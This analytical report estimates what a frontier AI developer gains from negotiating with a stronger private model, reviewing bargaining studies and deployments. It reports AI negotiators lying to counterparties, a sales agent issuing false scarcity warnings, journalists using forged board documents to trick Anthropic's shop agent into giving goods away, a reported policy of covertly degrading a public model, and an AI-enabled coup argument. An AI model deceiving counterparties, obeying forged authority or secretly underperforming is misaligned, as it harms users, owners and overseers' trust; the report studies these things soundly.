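| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 → 12 | 0.754 → 0.860 | 0.75 → 0.52 |

Claude Opus 4.5 still gains a lot from scaffolding, but Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash now do worse with it. A run counted as a deal only if both copies wrote down exactly the same terms, so some failures to reach a deal may be clerical errors that could be easily fixed. Even so, the scaffolding seems to have made some models better at designing deals and worse at completing them.

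Scaffolding made little difference to GPT-5's results against people. In the price case, its share rose from 58.1% to 62.4%, which could be chance. Adding this kind of software to a strong model probably wouldn't help a developer much, although a system built for one specific deal might do better.

Many of the weaker models that Zhu and colleagues considered had trouble knowing when to walk away. The researchers screened models with a case in which no deal is possible, because the buyer of a site insists on complete freedom to use it and the seller insists on preserving its current use. Of the 232 models that ran reliably, 83 failed to walk away in at least one of six attempts. The models in the main tests nearly always respected their own limits, and GPT-5 always did.

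### Lying and reputation

An AI negotiator might win a larger share by lying. To measure lying, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 read transcripts of negotiations between models, along with each side's private instructions, and count false statements of fact. These included inventing a boss's approval and misstating one's own limit, though many human negotiators would call the second an ordinary bluff. The counts agreed fairly well with those of two human annotators.

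Without scaffolding, GPT-5 told about 23 lies per 100 messages, compared with 40 for Gemini 3 Pro and 11 for Grok 4. Many models lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, told 23 lies per 100 messages in cases with several issues and 50 in the price-only case. With no other issues to trade, a negotiator has little to offer except claims about costs, deadlines and rival bids that the other side can't check.

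Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share of the surplus. Across 3,270 deals with more than one issue, a model that told one more lie per message than its opponent, which is a very large gap, took 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. A more typical gap of one standard deviation went with a difference of 1.9 points, which would be worth a little under $4m in the example of a company selling a division with a surplus of $200m.

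A better reputation, by contrast, was associated with a smaller share. Another model, GPT-5.2, scored each side on how suitable it seemed for repeat business, and a side with a typical lead in this score had a share 1.8 points smaller. Part of this link may come from the scoring itself, which gives credit for collaboration and for acknowledging the other side's costs, since a negotiator that concedes more will often look more collaborative.

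Neither result proves that lying or a bad reputation causes a larger share, and the models were bargaining against other models, not people. But the results give little support to the idea that an AI needs to deceive to bargain well. Grok 4 averaged more than half the surplus in both kinds of case while lying much less than most of its rivals. A frontier developer meets the same investors and officials repeatedly, so gaining two points on one deal would not make up for losing their trust.

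### Other tests with people

GPT-5.4 showed no advantage in an experiment by Fu and colleagues at the University of Osaka, which had better controls than PieArena's price case. Two players divide 100 points in at most three offers. Each delay cuts the first player's points to 60% of their value and the second player's to 40%, so the first player has the stronger position. The researchers assigned the roles at random, paid people according to their points in one randomly chosen round, recorded failures, and had a separate group of people play each other.

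| | Against another person | Against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Person's average as first player | 51.4 points | 56.3 points |
| Person's average as second player | 38.0 points | 36.7 points |
| Average of the two roles | 44.7 points | 46.5 points |
| Rounds with no agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% |

In the version where the model's points benefited nobody, people did slightly better against GPT-5.4 than against each other. Some of their gain came from fewer failed rounds, and some came from GPT-5.4 accepting less as second player than a person would have got in that role.

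It was hard to show skill in this setting. The players couldn't persuade each other because they exchanged only numbers, and they had nothing to find out because everyone knew what the points were worth. GPT-5.4 had the rules but no advice on strategy. It also remembered nothing between rounds, while its opponents played ten rounds and could learn. When it moved first, it offered 40 points in 128 of 130 rounds, a pattern that an opponent who played it repeatedly would soon notice. A company using a model in real negotiations would give it better instructions and a memory.

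In *Haggling with a bot* (2026), Chen and Huang had people play retailers who negotiated a wholesale price and a quantity with an AI supplier. According to a summary by Fu and colleagues, outcomes in most conditions were similar to established results for two people. The AI supplier won higher prices and a larger share only when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides exchanged structured offers without free conversation.

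One possible explanation is that the AI was better at calculation. A retailer who may be left with unsold stock has to weigh each price against uncertain demand, which is hard to do in one's head but easy for software. The arithmetic in the Osaka game was simple, so being good at it gave the AI no advantage. If this explanation is right, an AI's advantage should be largest in deals with complicated payoffs, and the other side could remove much of it with a decent spreadsheet. But the hiring case in PieArena also required a lot of calculation, and GPT-5 did no better than the students there. Free conversation or the students' coaching may have offset its advantage in calculation.

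*Brave new procurement deals* reports three experiments, one with professional negotiators and two with business undergraduates. The participants all played suppliers negotiating with a buyer based on ChatGPT. When the researchers told the chatbot to be competitive instead of collaborative, it won a bigger discount, better payment terms and a faster deal, but the suppliers trusted it less and were less keen to deal with it again. The experiments compare only two styles of chatbot, so they don't show whether either would beat a human buyer.

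Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, tested more people than any of these studies, but none of the people bargained with an AI. The 216 participants traded colored chips in groups of three, and the chips were worth different amounts to different players. Players knew only what the chips were worth to them, and they were paid their gains in real money. The researchers then ran the same games with groups of only AI players.

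With three colors of chip, the human groups achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and the best language-model groups achieved 62%. Groups of players run by a specialized program did better than both, reaching up to 80% across the different versions of the game. The program tracked which values were consistent with the trades other players had accepted or refused, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

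The totals were similar, but the players behaved differently. OpenAI's GPT-4o made cautious proposals that gave the other side a lot, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them. People asked for more even terms and were refused more often. Generosity within a group doesn't lower the group's total, because whatever one member gives away another receives. Against people, the same habit could leave GPT-4o with much less. The specialized program might also do worse against people, because it assumed that players accept any trade that leaves them better off, and people often turn down terms they consider unfair.

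The models in this study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from May 2024, so their results are almost no guide to what a current model could do. The specialized program is more interesting for a company that wants a private negotiator. It was not good with language, but it beat both language models by carefully tracking what each refusal revealed. A current model could use a similar program as a tool.

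### How current the tests are

Published tests lag well behind the models now in use. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the Osaka experiment with GPT-5.4 took place in March 2026. No published test appears to have had people bargain with a model released in the second half of 2026, let alone one that its developer has kept private.

Newer models are more capable in general, but PieArena suggests they don't always take a larger share. GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5, averaged only 49% of the surplus against other models when both had scaffolding, compared with 60% for GPT-5. It did worse despite being slightly better at arithmetic and having one of the best reputation scores. Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, and progress on that may not make them tougher negotiators unless someone asks for it.

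These tests also leave out AI advisers, which matter more than AI agents for a frontier developer's largest deals. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a registered trial on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu, comes closer to testing them. Its researchers planned to randomly assign 2,000 contacts between buyers and real sellers to four conditions, to find out whether AI assistance improves the buyers' results. They will record the final price and whether the bargaining succeeds. The trial was due to end in May 2026, but its registry entry still lists it as ongoing.

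## Checking the test results against real transactions

Companies that use AI negotiators with real suppliers and customers don't know the other side's reservation price, so they can't calculate shares of the surplus as researchers can with invented deals. They usually report savings instead, measured against an earlier or expected price. A 3% saving equals 10% of the surplus if the surplus is 30% of the price, but 30% of the surplus if the surplus is 10% of the price.

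The real transactions show that AI negotiators can close many small deals with people for real money. But no company appears to have published a comparison of the prices its AI got with the prices a competent person would have got on the same deals.

### Walmart's suppliers

The best-documented case is older than today's language models. According to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022), Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Paying people to negotiate with those suppliers would have cost more than it gained.

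In 2021, Walmart Canada tried using a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers of goods and services it uses itself, such as carts and fleet services. The chatbot followed structured scripts to ask for discounts or more time to pay. In return, it could offer 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before ending a contract that Walmart could otherwise end immediately, and sometimes a chance of more business.

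Walmart invited about 100 suppliers and 89 took part. The chatbot reached a deal with 64% of them, in 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% of the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. After Walmart revised the scripts and expanded the chatbot's use to the United States, Chile and South Africa, the chatbot closed deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached and saved 3%.

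DeWitt ran the project at Walmart, so these figures aren't independent. Walmart's buyers also picked suppliers who seemed likely to welcome a negotiation, in categories with clear room for better terms. Walmart would otherwise not have negotiated with most of these suppliers, so the 3% saving mainly reflects the benefit of negotiating at all. A human buyer with enough time might have saved more than that, or less.

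The reported saving also leaves out what Walmart gave up. The notice periods seem to create value, because a small supplier gains a lot from security that probably costs Walmart little. Longer payment terms may reduce the total value. If Walmart borrows at 5% a year and a supplier at 12%, ten extra days to pay are worth 0.14% of the bill to Walmart and cost the supplier 0.33%.

In interviews after the pilot, 83% of suppliers who had reached a deal called the system easy to use. The figure leaves out the third or so who hadn't reached one. Suppliers liked being able to make counteroffers and think at their own pace, but several would still have preferred to meet face to face, and others found the script wordy and disliked that they couldn't go back a step. A teaching case on Walmart and the shipping company Maersk, from Arizona State University's Thunderbird business school, mentions strained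 supplier relationships alongside the savings.

### Procurement in 2025 and 2026

Companies now give such systems more authority. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), a trade-press report, says Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale, with binding contracts. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's logistics center (CTL), reports that Walmart lets its system settle restocking terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval, while at Maersk an expert approves the final agreement. It also reports that Maersk's AI got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier.

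Most of the numbers come from companies that sell the software. In its profile for the trade conference ProcureCon East, Pactum claims gains of 3–10% of the value of negotiated contracts. Walmart's result is at the bottom of that range. Vertice (2026) launched an agent for buying software and announced that it had already negotiated $500m of spending in more than 4,000 negotiations, or no more than $125,000 each on average. The $500m is the total spending negotiated, so it doesn't show how much buyers saved.

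In an October 2026 interview, reported in Chinese by 鲍 in *a16z对话*, Vladimir Keil, who runs a procurement start-up called Lio, attributed the gain to purchases below $50,000, which he says big companies never bothered to haggle over. A start-up could send one a $40,000 bill and expect no argument, he says. Because nobody was negotiating these purchases, even a mediocre agent is an improvement. Lio's customers start with deals worth $10,000 or $20,000, with a person approving every round, and some later let the agent handle deals worth hundreds of thousands of dollars by itself.

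For supply contracts worth hundreds of millions, Lio has people negotiate and uses the AI as an adviser. If a supplier demands 10% more because oil has gone up 10%, the software advises that a fair increase is about 4%, because only 30% of the part is oil-based. (Multiplying 10% by 30% gives 3%.) Keil has an interest in praising these agents, so the admission that people still negotiate the largest contracts is more believable than Keil's other claims.

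Some independent evidence comes from procurement, though it concerns how suppliers react to a bot more than how well the bot bargains. Emory Business describes a field experiment in which Ruomeng Cui and two colleagues asked for quotes on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale platform. Cui says in Goizueta Business School's *Do Wholesalers Discriminate Against AI in Procurement Practices?* that suppliers assume a plain chatbot knows nothing about the market, so they have no reason to offer it a good price. Discounts rose when the buyer signaled that it was using a smart AI.

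### Haggling with consumers

Sellers on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu can let an AI agent bargain for them. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent, which Alibaba staff built partly because sellers are often offline when a buyer writes. One module works out what price the buyer is offering, a second chooses an action such as a counteroffer or a refusal, and a third writes the message. The agent picks its style of persuasion at random from seven options. One is to warn that the item may sell out soon, so the agent can give that warning even if no one else is interested.

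Kong and colleagues compared the full agent with simpler versions of itself. The last column below shows where the price lies between the seller's lowest acceptable price (0%) and the listed price (100%).

| Version | Talks ending in a deal | Price achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 55.3% | 4.8% |
| With price tracking | 68.2% | 14.9% |
| With planned actions | 56.1% | 11.3% |
| With persuasion styles | 59.6% | 9.6% |
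| With anticipation of the buyer's moves | 60.8% | 11.7% |
| All four | 69.3% | 15.4% |

Keeping track of the numbers produced nearly the whole improvement. The full agent was still a weak haggler. For an item listed at 200 yuan with a floor of 150, 15.4% means a price of about 158 yuan, compared with 152 for the plain model. (Kong and colleagues write that a higher score favors the buyer, but their own formula gives a higher score for a higher price.)

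Thousands of sellers tried the agent, but GPT-4o judged from the text whether a deal had occurred and at what price, so the results aren't a record of what buyers paid. The test also didn't compare the agent with human sellers. Xianyu Technology, the platform's engineering team, tested another bargaining assistant against a control group and reports that replies and completed sales each rose 4%, but neither figure measures price.

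*AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a registered trial on Xianyu, should fill this gap. It has four groups of buyers: some bargain alone, some get information from an AI, some send AI-written messages they can't change, and some can edit the AI's messages. Comparing the groups would separate the value of more information from the value of better wording.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers another large set of field tests, seven randomized experiments with AI on a cross-border shopping platform. AI raised sales by between 0 and 16.3%, but prices were held constant, so the gains are evidence of better service rather than better bargaining.

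The most careful comparison between AI and people comes from debt collection, where the amount owed is mostly fixed and the caller tries to get the borrower to pay it. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers. By day five, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers had.

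Human callers then took over all the cases, and the gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 but barely narrowed over the following 11 months. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1–2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments. Human callers rang more often, which explains some of the early gap, but even in the first call borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 points lower with the AI.

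The lender's AI dates from around 2021, and one upgrade that year raised its early collections by 3 points, so a current voice model could do far better. Parloa, a vendor, claims in its customer story *Debt collection* (2026) that 66% of borrowers committed to pay when an AI called and 51% when a person did. But the AI may have had easier cases unless Parloa's customer assigned borrowers at random.

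AI did better as an adviser to debt collectors. *Artificial Intelligence and Debt Collection* (Zhou and Wang, 2024) reports a randomized experiment in the Netherlands in which an algorithm decided whom to call. Its choices brought in more repayments with fewer calls than the collection officers' own. Part of the advantage came from information in the notes collectors had typed after earlier conversations.

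### The shopkeeper that gave things away

In all these cases, the company controlled the terms and the other side had little chance to test the software. In 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs ran almost the opposite experiment, putting a version of Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shopkeeper, "Claudius", chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the chat app Slack.

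Claudius bargained badly. Anthropic reports that customers talked it into numerous discount codes, and that it gave away items as expensive as a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than they had cost, which caused the shop's steepest loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

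The first phase used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company switched to Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, showed Claudius what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes.

The company also added a second AI as chief executive to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that both were too generous because it had trained them to be helpful.

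The Wall Street Journal's newsroom then tested both versions over three weeks in late 2025. According to Joanna Stern's account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, the first version followed its rules with a handful of people but began to break them once nearly 70 journalists could write to it. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading it to hold a free-for-all. Another invented a company rule against charging, and it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

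The version with the AI chief executive held out until a reporter produced a forged company document and fake board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers. The two AIs then made everything free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs think a long backlog of messages may have made the model lose track of its instructions. Anthropic also said this model had fewer guardrails than the ones it sells.

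The journalists won mostly by convincing Claudius that its owner's instructions had changed, which in effect changed its reservation price, rather than by haggling. In PieArena, GPT-5 always kept to its limits, but it faced each student for only six rounds, and the students were trying to negotiate a deal rather than pose as whoever had set those limits.

The models used in the shop are now more than a year old, and Andon Labs has moved on to larger businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that its agents run a store and a café, where the lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. This doesn't show whether the agents are harder to fool.

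### What would carry over to a single large deal

Applying Walmart's 3% to a large acquisition would be a mistake. People already negotiate hard over purchases of that size, so the AI would not be handling a deal they had neglected. In the earlier example of a division that would sell for $900m after an even split, a 3% saving would be $27m, or 13.5 percentage points of the $200m surplus, which is more than GPT-5's lead over the students in the price case.

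Walmart also started from a strong position, because most of the suppliers needed it more than it needed any one of them, and it could end their contracts without notice. A frontier developer has similar leverage over a caterer, but usually not over a government or the investor it hopes will lead its next funding round.

The benefit of careful calculation should carry over better. Price tracking helped the Xianyu agent more than any persuasion style did, and Keil's oil example involves the same skill in a contract worth hundreds of millions. But in a big deal the other side also has analysts and spreadsheets, so the advantage is having the right number during the meeting instead of the next morning.

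Before Walmart's chatbot could negotiate, staff had to specify what they would give up for each change in the payment date. A developer could use an AI adviser to work out similar trades between, say, valuation, board seats and voting rights before meeting an investor, and then have people negotiate.

The journalists' tricks are a bigger danger in a large deal, because a counterparty with $20m at stake has more reason to try them than someone who wants free snacks. Price limits that the model can't change, and a person's signature on the final terms, would block the crudest tricks. A model that only advises an executive might also believe a forged board resolution, but the executive can phone a director before conceding anything.

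## Estimating the value of a better model than the other side's

A company or government negotiating with a frontier developer can buy access to a strong public model the same day and use it to estimate the developer's reservation price, check the figures and draft a reply. GPT-5's 60% against unaided students is therefore weak evidence of what a private model would win from a well-prepared counterparty. The developer's advantage is the gap between its private model and the best one the other side can buy, and that gap could be small even if both models bargain much better than people.

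### What a developer can keep to itself

A developer could have a newer model than its counterparties, spend more computing power on each deal, use data that nobody else has, or run its model without the limits it places on the public version.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows that gaps between private and public models exist. Because the model was so good at hacking, in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations to help them secure their software. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on June 9, so most outsiders waited about two months. Anthropic presumably had Mythos Preview for longer, since it had to test the model before announcing it.

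*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If the model's lead was that uneven within hacking, it is a poor guide to its lead in bargaining, which no published test appears to have measured.

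Extra computing power is easier for the other side to match. In the earlier example of a division sold with a surplus of $200m, each percentage point of the surplus is worth $2m, so either side could sensibly spend $100,000 on having a model rehearse the talks and check every clause. The developer pays less for computing power, but cost is unlikely to hold back either side in a deal of this size.

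Private data can be valuable without any difference in models. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field study in which Dubé and Misra estimated that using customer data to set individual prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers as a group lost 23% of their surplus, although more than 60% of them got a lower price.

That firm could learn from many similar sales, but a developer seeking money from a sovereign wealth fund has only a few comparable deals. A closer parallel is a developer negotiating a contract renewal with a corporate customer. The developer may be able to see how heavily the customer's staff use its model, which is a good clue to what the customer would pay.

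Better data can also prevent a deal, as Xie's theoretical model shows. Suppose serving a customer costs a developer $60m, and the developer's data suggest that the service is worth $100m to the customer. An even split of the surplus puts the price at $80m. If the customer's own AI estimates the value at only $70m, an even split puts the price at $65m, and paying $80m looks like a loss to the customer. Both sides want an even split, but they can't agree on a price. Evidence can save the deal, but only if the customer can check how much the service is worth.

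Finally, limits on the public model could create a gap. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, in which the company said it would make the model less effective at some AI research without telling the user. The methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic abandoned the policy after researchers criticized it.

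Those limits had nothing to do with bargaining, and there is no sign that any developer has made its public model worse at negotiating. But the episode shows that a developer can create a gap by weakening its public model as well as by improving the one it keeps private, and that customers might not be able to tell. An investor or government preparing to negotiate with a developer would be wise to take advice from another company's model.

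However, not every limit creates a gap. Anthropic says that during training it held back skill at some AI research in both Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Removing the limits on lying might not help much either, because lying was associated with little extra surplus in PieArena.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the best evidence on what happens when one side has a stronger model, because the people and goods were real and Anthropic assigned the models at random. In December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted it to negotiate. Each got $100 to spend. Their agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees.

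Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People exchanged goods only after one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparison between the models comes from the mixed runs, whose deals weren't carried out, so nobody lost money to a better model.

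The table gives Anthropic's estimates of what a person gained by having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
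| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average sale price was $20.05 (the median was $12), so the price effects are about 12–13% of the average. These effects nearly cancel when both sides upgrade, so having the better model was worth something only when the other side lacked it. Replacing Haiku with Opus for both seller and buyer would raise the estimated price by only 23 cents.

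Some of the gain probably came from leverage rather than bargaining skill. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 because several buyers bid it up. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. Anthropic also warns that its price estimates cover only completed sales and may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising deals.

In the cleanest example, a broken folding bike with the same seller and buyer each time sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Across the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average.

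As with Walmart's savings, these percentages don't carry over to a large deal. Second-hand goods have wide bargaining ranges relative to their price, because an owner may be happy to get rid of something that a colleague would pay full price for. If the average surplus equaled the average price, the seller's extra $2.68 was about 13% of the surplus. If the surplus was half the price, it was about 27%.

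The gap between Opus and Haiku is also wider than a serious counterparty would accept, because someone negotiating over $200m would not choose the cheapest model available.

People with Haiku mostly didn't notice that they had done worse. After the experiment, participants ranked their results from all four runs without knowing which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. Fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides.

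The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. With 28 people, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 preferred Opus, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference. People may also care less about two or three dollars than about which snowboard they get. Still, they could compare all four outcomes side by side, whereas a counterparty in a real deal sees only its own.

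Telling an agent to be aggressive made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and adjusting for those prices reduced the gain to about $1. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference well within what chance could produce. But participants chose their own instructions, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between randomly assigned models.

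### Project Swap and other simulations

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), removed that weakness by having the company set the agents' instructions. Employees each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. Each person also ranked ten books so that the researchers could score how well the agent had done. 201 employees in six offices took part, according to Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), an article in the Swedish business paper Realtid. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also supposed to help everyone get a book they liked.

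Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result by roughly 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, about six times the 0.02 gained by the ruthless agents. The comparison of models comes from simulations in which Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions.

The ruthless agents' small lead might have been even smaller if the other agents had been less generous. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技, reports that some of the cooperative agents took books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

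Anthropic concludes that the agents' limited knowledge of their owners held the market back more than poor trading did. After the chat, an agent put two books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A developer can avoid much of this problem in its own deals by giving its model board papers, forecasts and a long list of priorities. Its counterparty can do the same with a public model, and a careful brief could make up for part of any gap between the two models, especially if the developer's executives haven't agreed on what they want.

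Anthropic notes that Project Deal's results resemble those of an earlier simulation, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which AI agents represented both consumers and merchants. Some models got much better terms for their users than others did, and some made mistakes that cost their users money, such as overspending.

Yale has also publicized an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, which it says gives some of the clearest answers yet about which system wins and why. But according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement names neither the models nor the winner, so it doesn't help estimate the gap between models.

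### When the stronger model doesn't take more

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew how strong demand was and the seller didn't, and they bargained over the quantity supplied and the payment. The study compared the results with what fully rational players would do.

More capable models created more value. Ignoring the cost of delay, the top models got 98.9% of the largest possible surplus and the weakest got 91.0%. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the top models never did.

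Capability predicted who got the surplus less reliably. A company's stronger models usually did better than its weaker ones. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. But when top models from different companies met, their shares varied widely by company. Google's Gemini got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, an average of 57.5%. Alibaba's Qwen, though highly capable, kept only 27% as a seller, the worst result of the three.

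When the models played against copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's, so equal capability doesn't guarantee an equal split. These differences probably come from how each company trains its models, and a developer that wanted a good negotiator could remove them through training.

The study's instructions to its agents mattered much more than Anthropic's did. The amount of value each side was told it would lose with each round of delay explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment was designed to produce. That percentage partly reflects how widely the researchers varied this amount compared with everything else. Even so, it suggests that a company could gain by telling its agent that it would lose less from delay than it really would.

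In the study, each agent knew the other's stated patience. A real counterparty would have to infer it from the agent's behavior, and might wait to see whether the company was bluffing. The company would also still bear the real losses from any delay. Even if the trick worked, it would not widen the gap between a private and a public model, because anyone with a public model can use it too.

### What explains the different results

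Anthropic compared two of its own models, which it had presumably trained to behave in similar ways. The supply-chain study also compared models from different companies, where differences in habits can outweigh differences in capability. This may happen even within one company, since GPT-5.2 took a smaller share than the older GPT-5 in PieArena.

The tasks were different too. In Project Deal, the agents had to find a trading partner, guess what an item might sell for and choose between several conversations. The supply-chain agents had one partner each, and their instructions gave them the profit formulas and the probabilities of high and low demand. A stronger model has fewer chances to outperform a weaker one when both start with most of the relevant facts. Large deals, like Project Deal, start with many of those facts unknown, though the people involved would do much of the searching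 themselves.

Telling an agent to "be aggressive" mostly changes its manner, while giving it a figure for the cost of delay changes which offers it should accept. This can't fully explain the effect of instructions, though, because telling models to bargain harder did help the unusually soft negotiators in O'Neill and colleagues' Risk game.

Instructions will also look more important in any study that gives everyone the same model. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which results depended on how people prompted their agents, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that the study held the model fixed. The organizers of an international contest with 286 entrants and 182,812 negotiations also found that prompts were a central reason some agents did better than others. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*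 reports that "warmer" agents did better in that contest, which is another reason to doubt that a developer would gain much by making its model less polite.

### A rough figure for the gap

In the supply-chain study, the split moved by roughly 17 points when a stronger and a weaker model from the same company swapped roles. That change includes the stronger model's advantage twice, once in each role, so the advantage is worth about 8.5 points. In the sale of the division, that would be $17m.

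A counterparty with the best public model should lose less than this, because its model would be only months behind the private one, a smaller gap than the one between a company's best model and a cheaper one. As buyers, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini differed by only 2.7 points, or $5.4m in the same deal. The private model might have no advantage at all if its developer had improved its coding and science but not its negotiation.

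A reasonable range for the gap is zero to nine points of the surplus, with three as a middle guess. This is a judgment based on a few simulations, none of which included a privately held model. A sudden leap in capability could push the gap above nine points. But the estimate assumes that the models negotiate with each other directly, and an executive who takes advice from one will probably capture only part of its advantage. If the other side uses no AI, the tests against people are a better guide.

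There may be less to gain from value creation. If both sides' models find 98.9% of the available surplus, a better one can add at most 1.1%, or $2.2m on a surplus of $200m. Real deals are messier than the supply-chain game, and models probably miss more of the surplus in them. But two good models are likely to find most of the obvious trades, so the holder may benefit when its counterparty uses a strong public model, because a weak one might miss trades that would help both sides.

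### What rules should an agent follow?

Developers may soon sell bargaining skill they could keep for themselves. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should represent people in negotiations. According to Colliander, the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. Possible uses range from haggling over a purchase to negotiating a salary. Anthropic declined to comment.

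One idea was for the user to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and rules. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check in with its owner, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". 凤凰网科技 also reports that the company was working on norms for negotiations between models.

Project Swap's researchers suggest that AI agents may need to meet requirements like those for human agents, and to pass a test of whether they have understood their clients. American stockbrokers, for example, must look for the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams.

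A product based on these ideas could narrow the gap by letting counterparties buy an agent designed to negotiate. It could also widen the gap, because a public agent that has to seek a reasonable outcome for both sides might concede more than a private one that doesn't. It therefore matters whether a developer follows its own norms when it negotiates for itself, which none of the reported proposals covers.

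### The argument about exclusive access

Some researchers' worries about private models go far beyond bargaining. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that exclusive access to advanced AI could help a small group seize power. They note that only a few organizations develop the most capable systems, and that once AI can do most AI research, the leading one might pull far ahead of its rivals. Its executives, or officials who control it, could then keep the best systems for themselves, perhaps citing security. They would have the equivalent of a huge expert workforce for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, so they would no longer need help from many people who might refuse it.

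The bargaining experiments support one small part of this argument, that people with a better model can get more out of people with a worse one, who may not realize it. Colliander reports a milder concern from Michelle Vaccaro, a Harvard professor who studies negotiations between AI agents. She thinks strong models could help people who could never afford a negotiator, but differences in bargaining power could grow if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

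The experiments don't test the rest of the argument. A skilled bargainer still needs the other side's consent, whereas a group trying to seize power wants to take away the ability to refuse. A developer that won three extra points in every deal would be richer, but its investors and government could still say no. Hacking or weapons could directly weaken their ability to refuse, but winning a larger share in a book swap or a supply contract isn't evidence about whether a model could do that. The models in these tests were also much closer in ability than the ones Davidson and colleagues have in mind.

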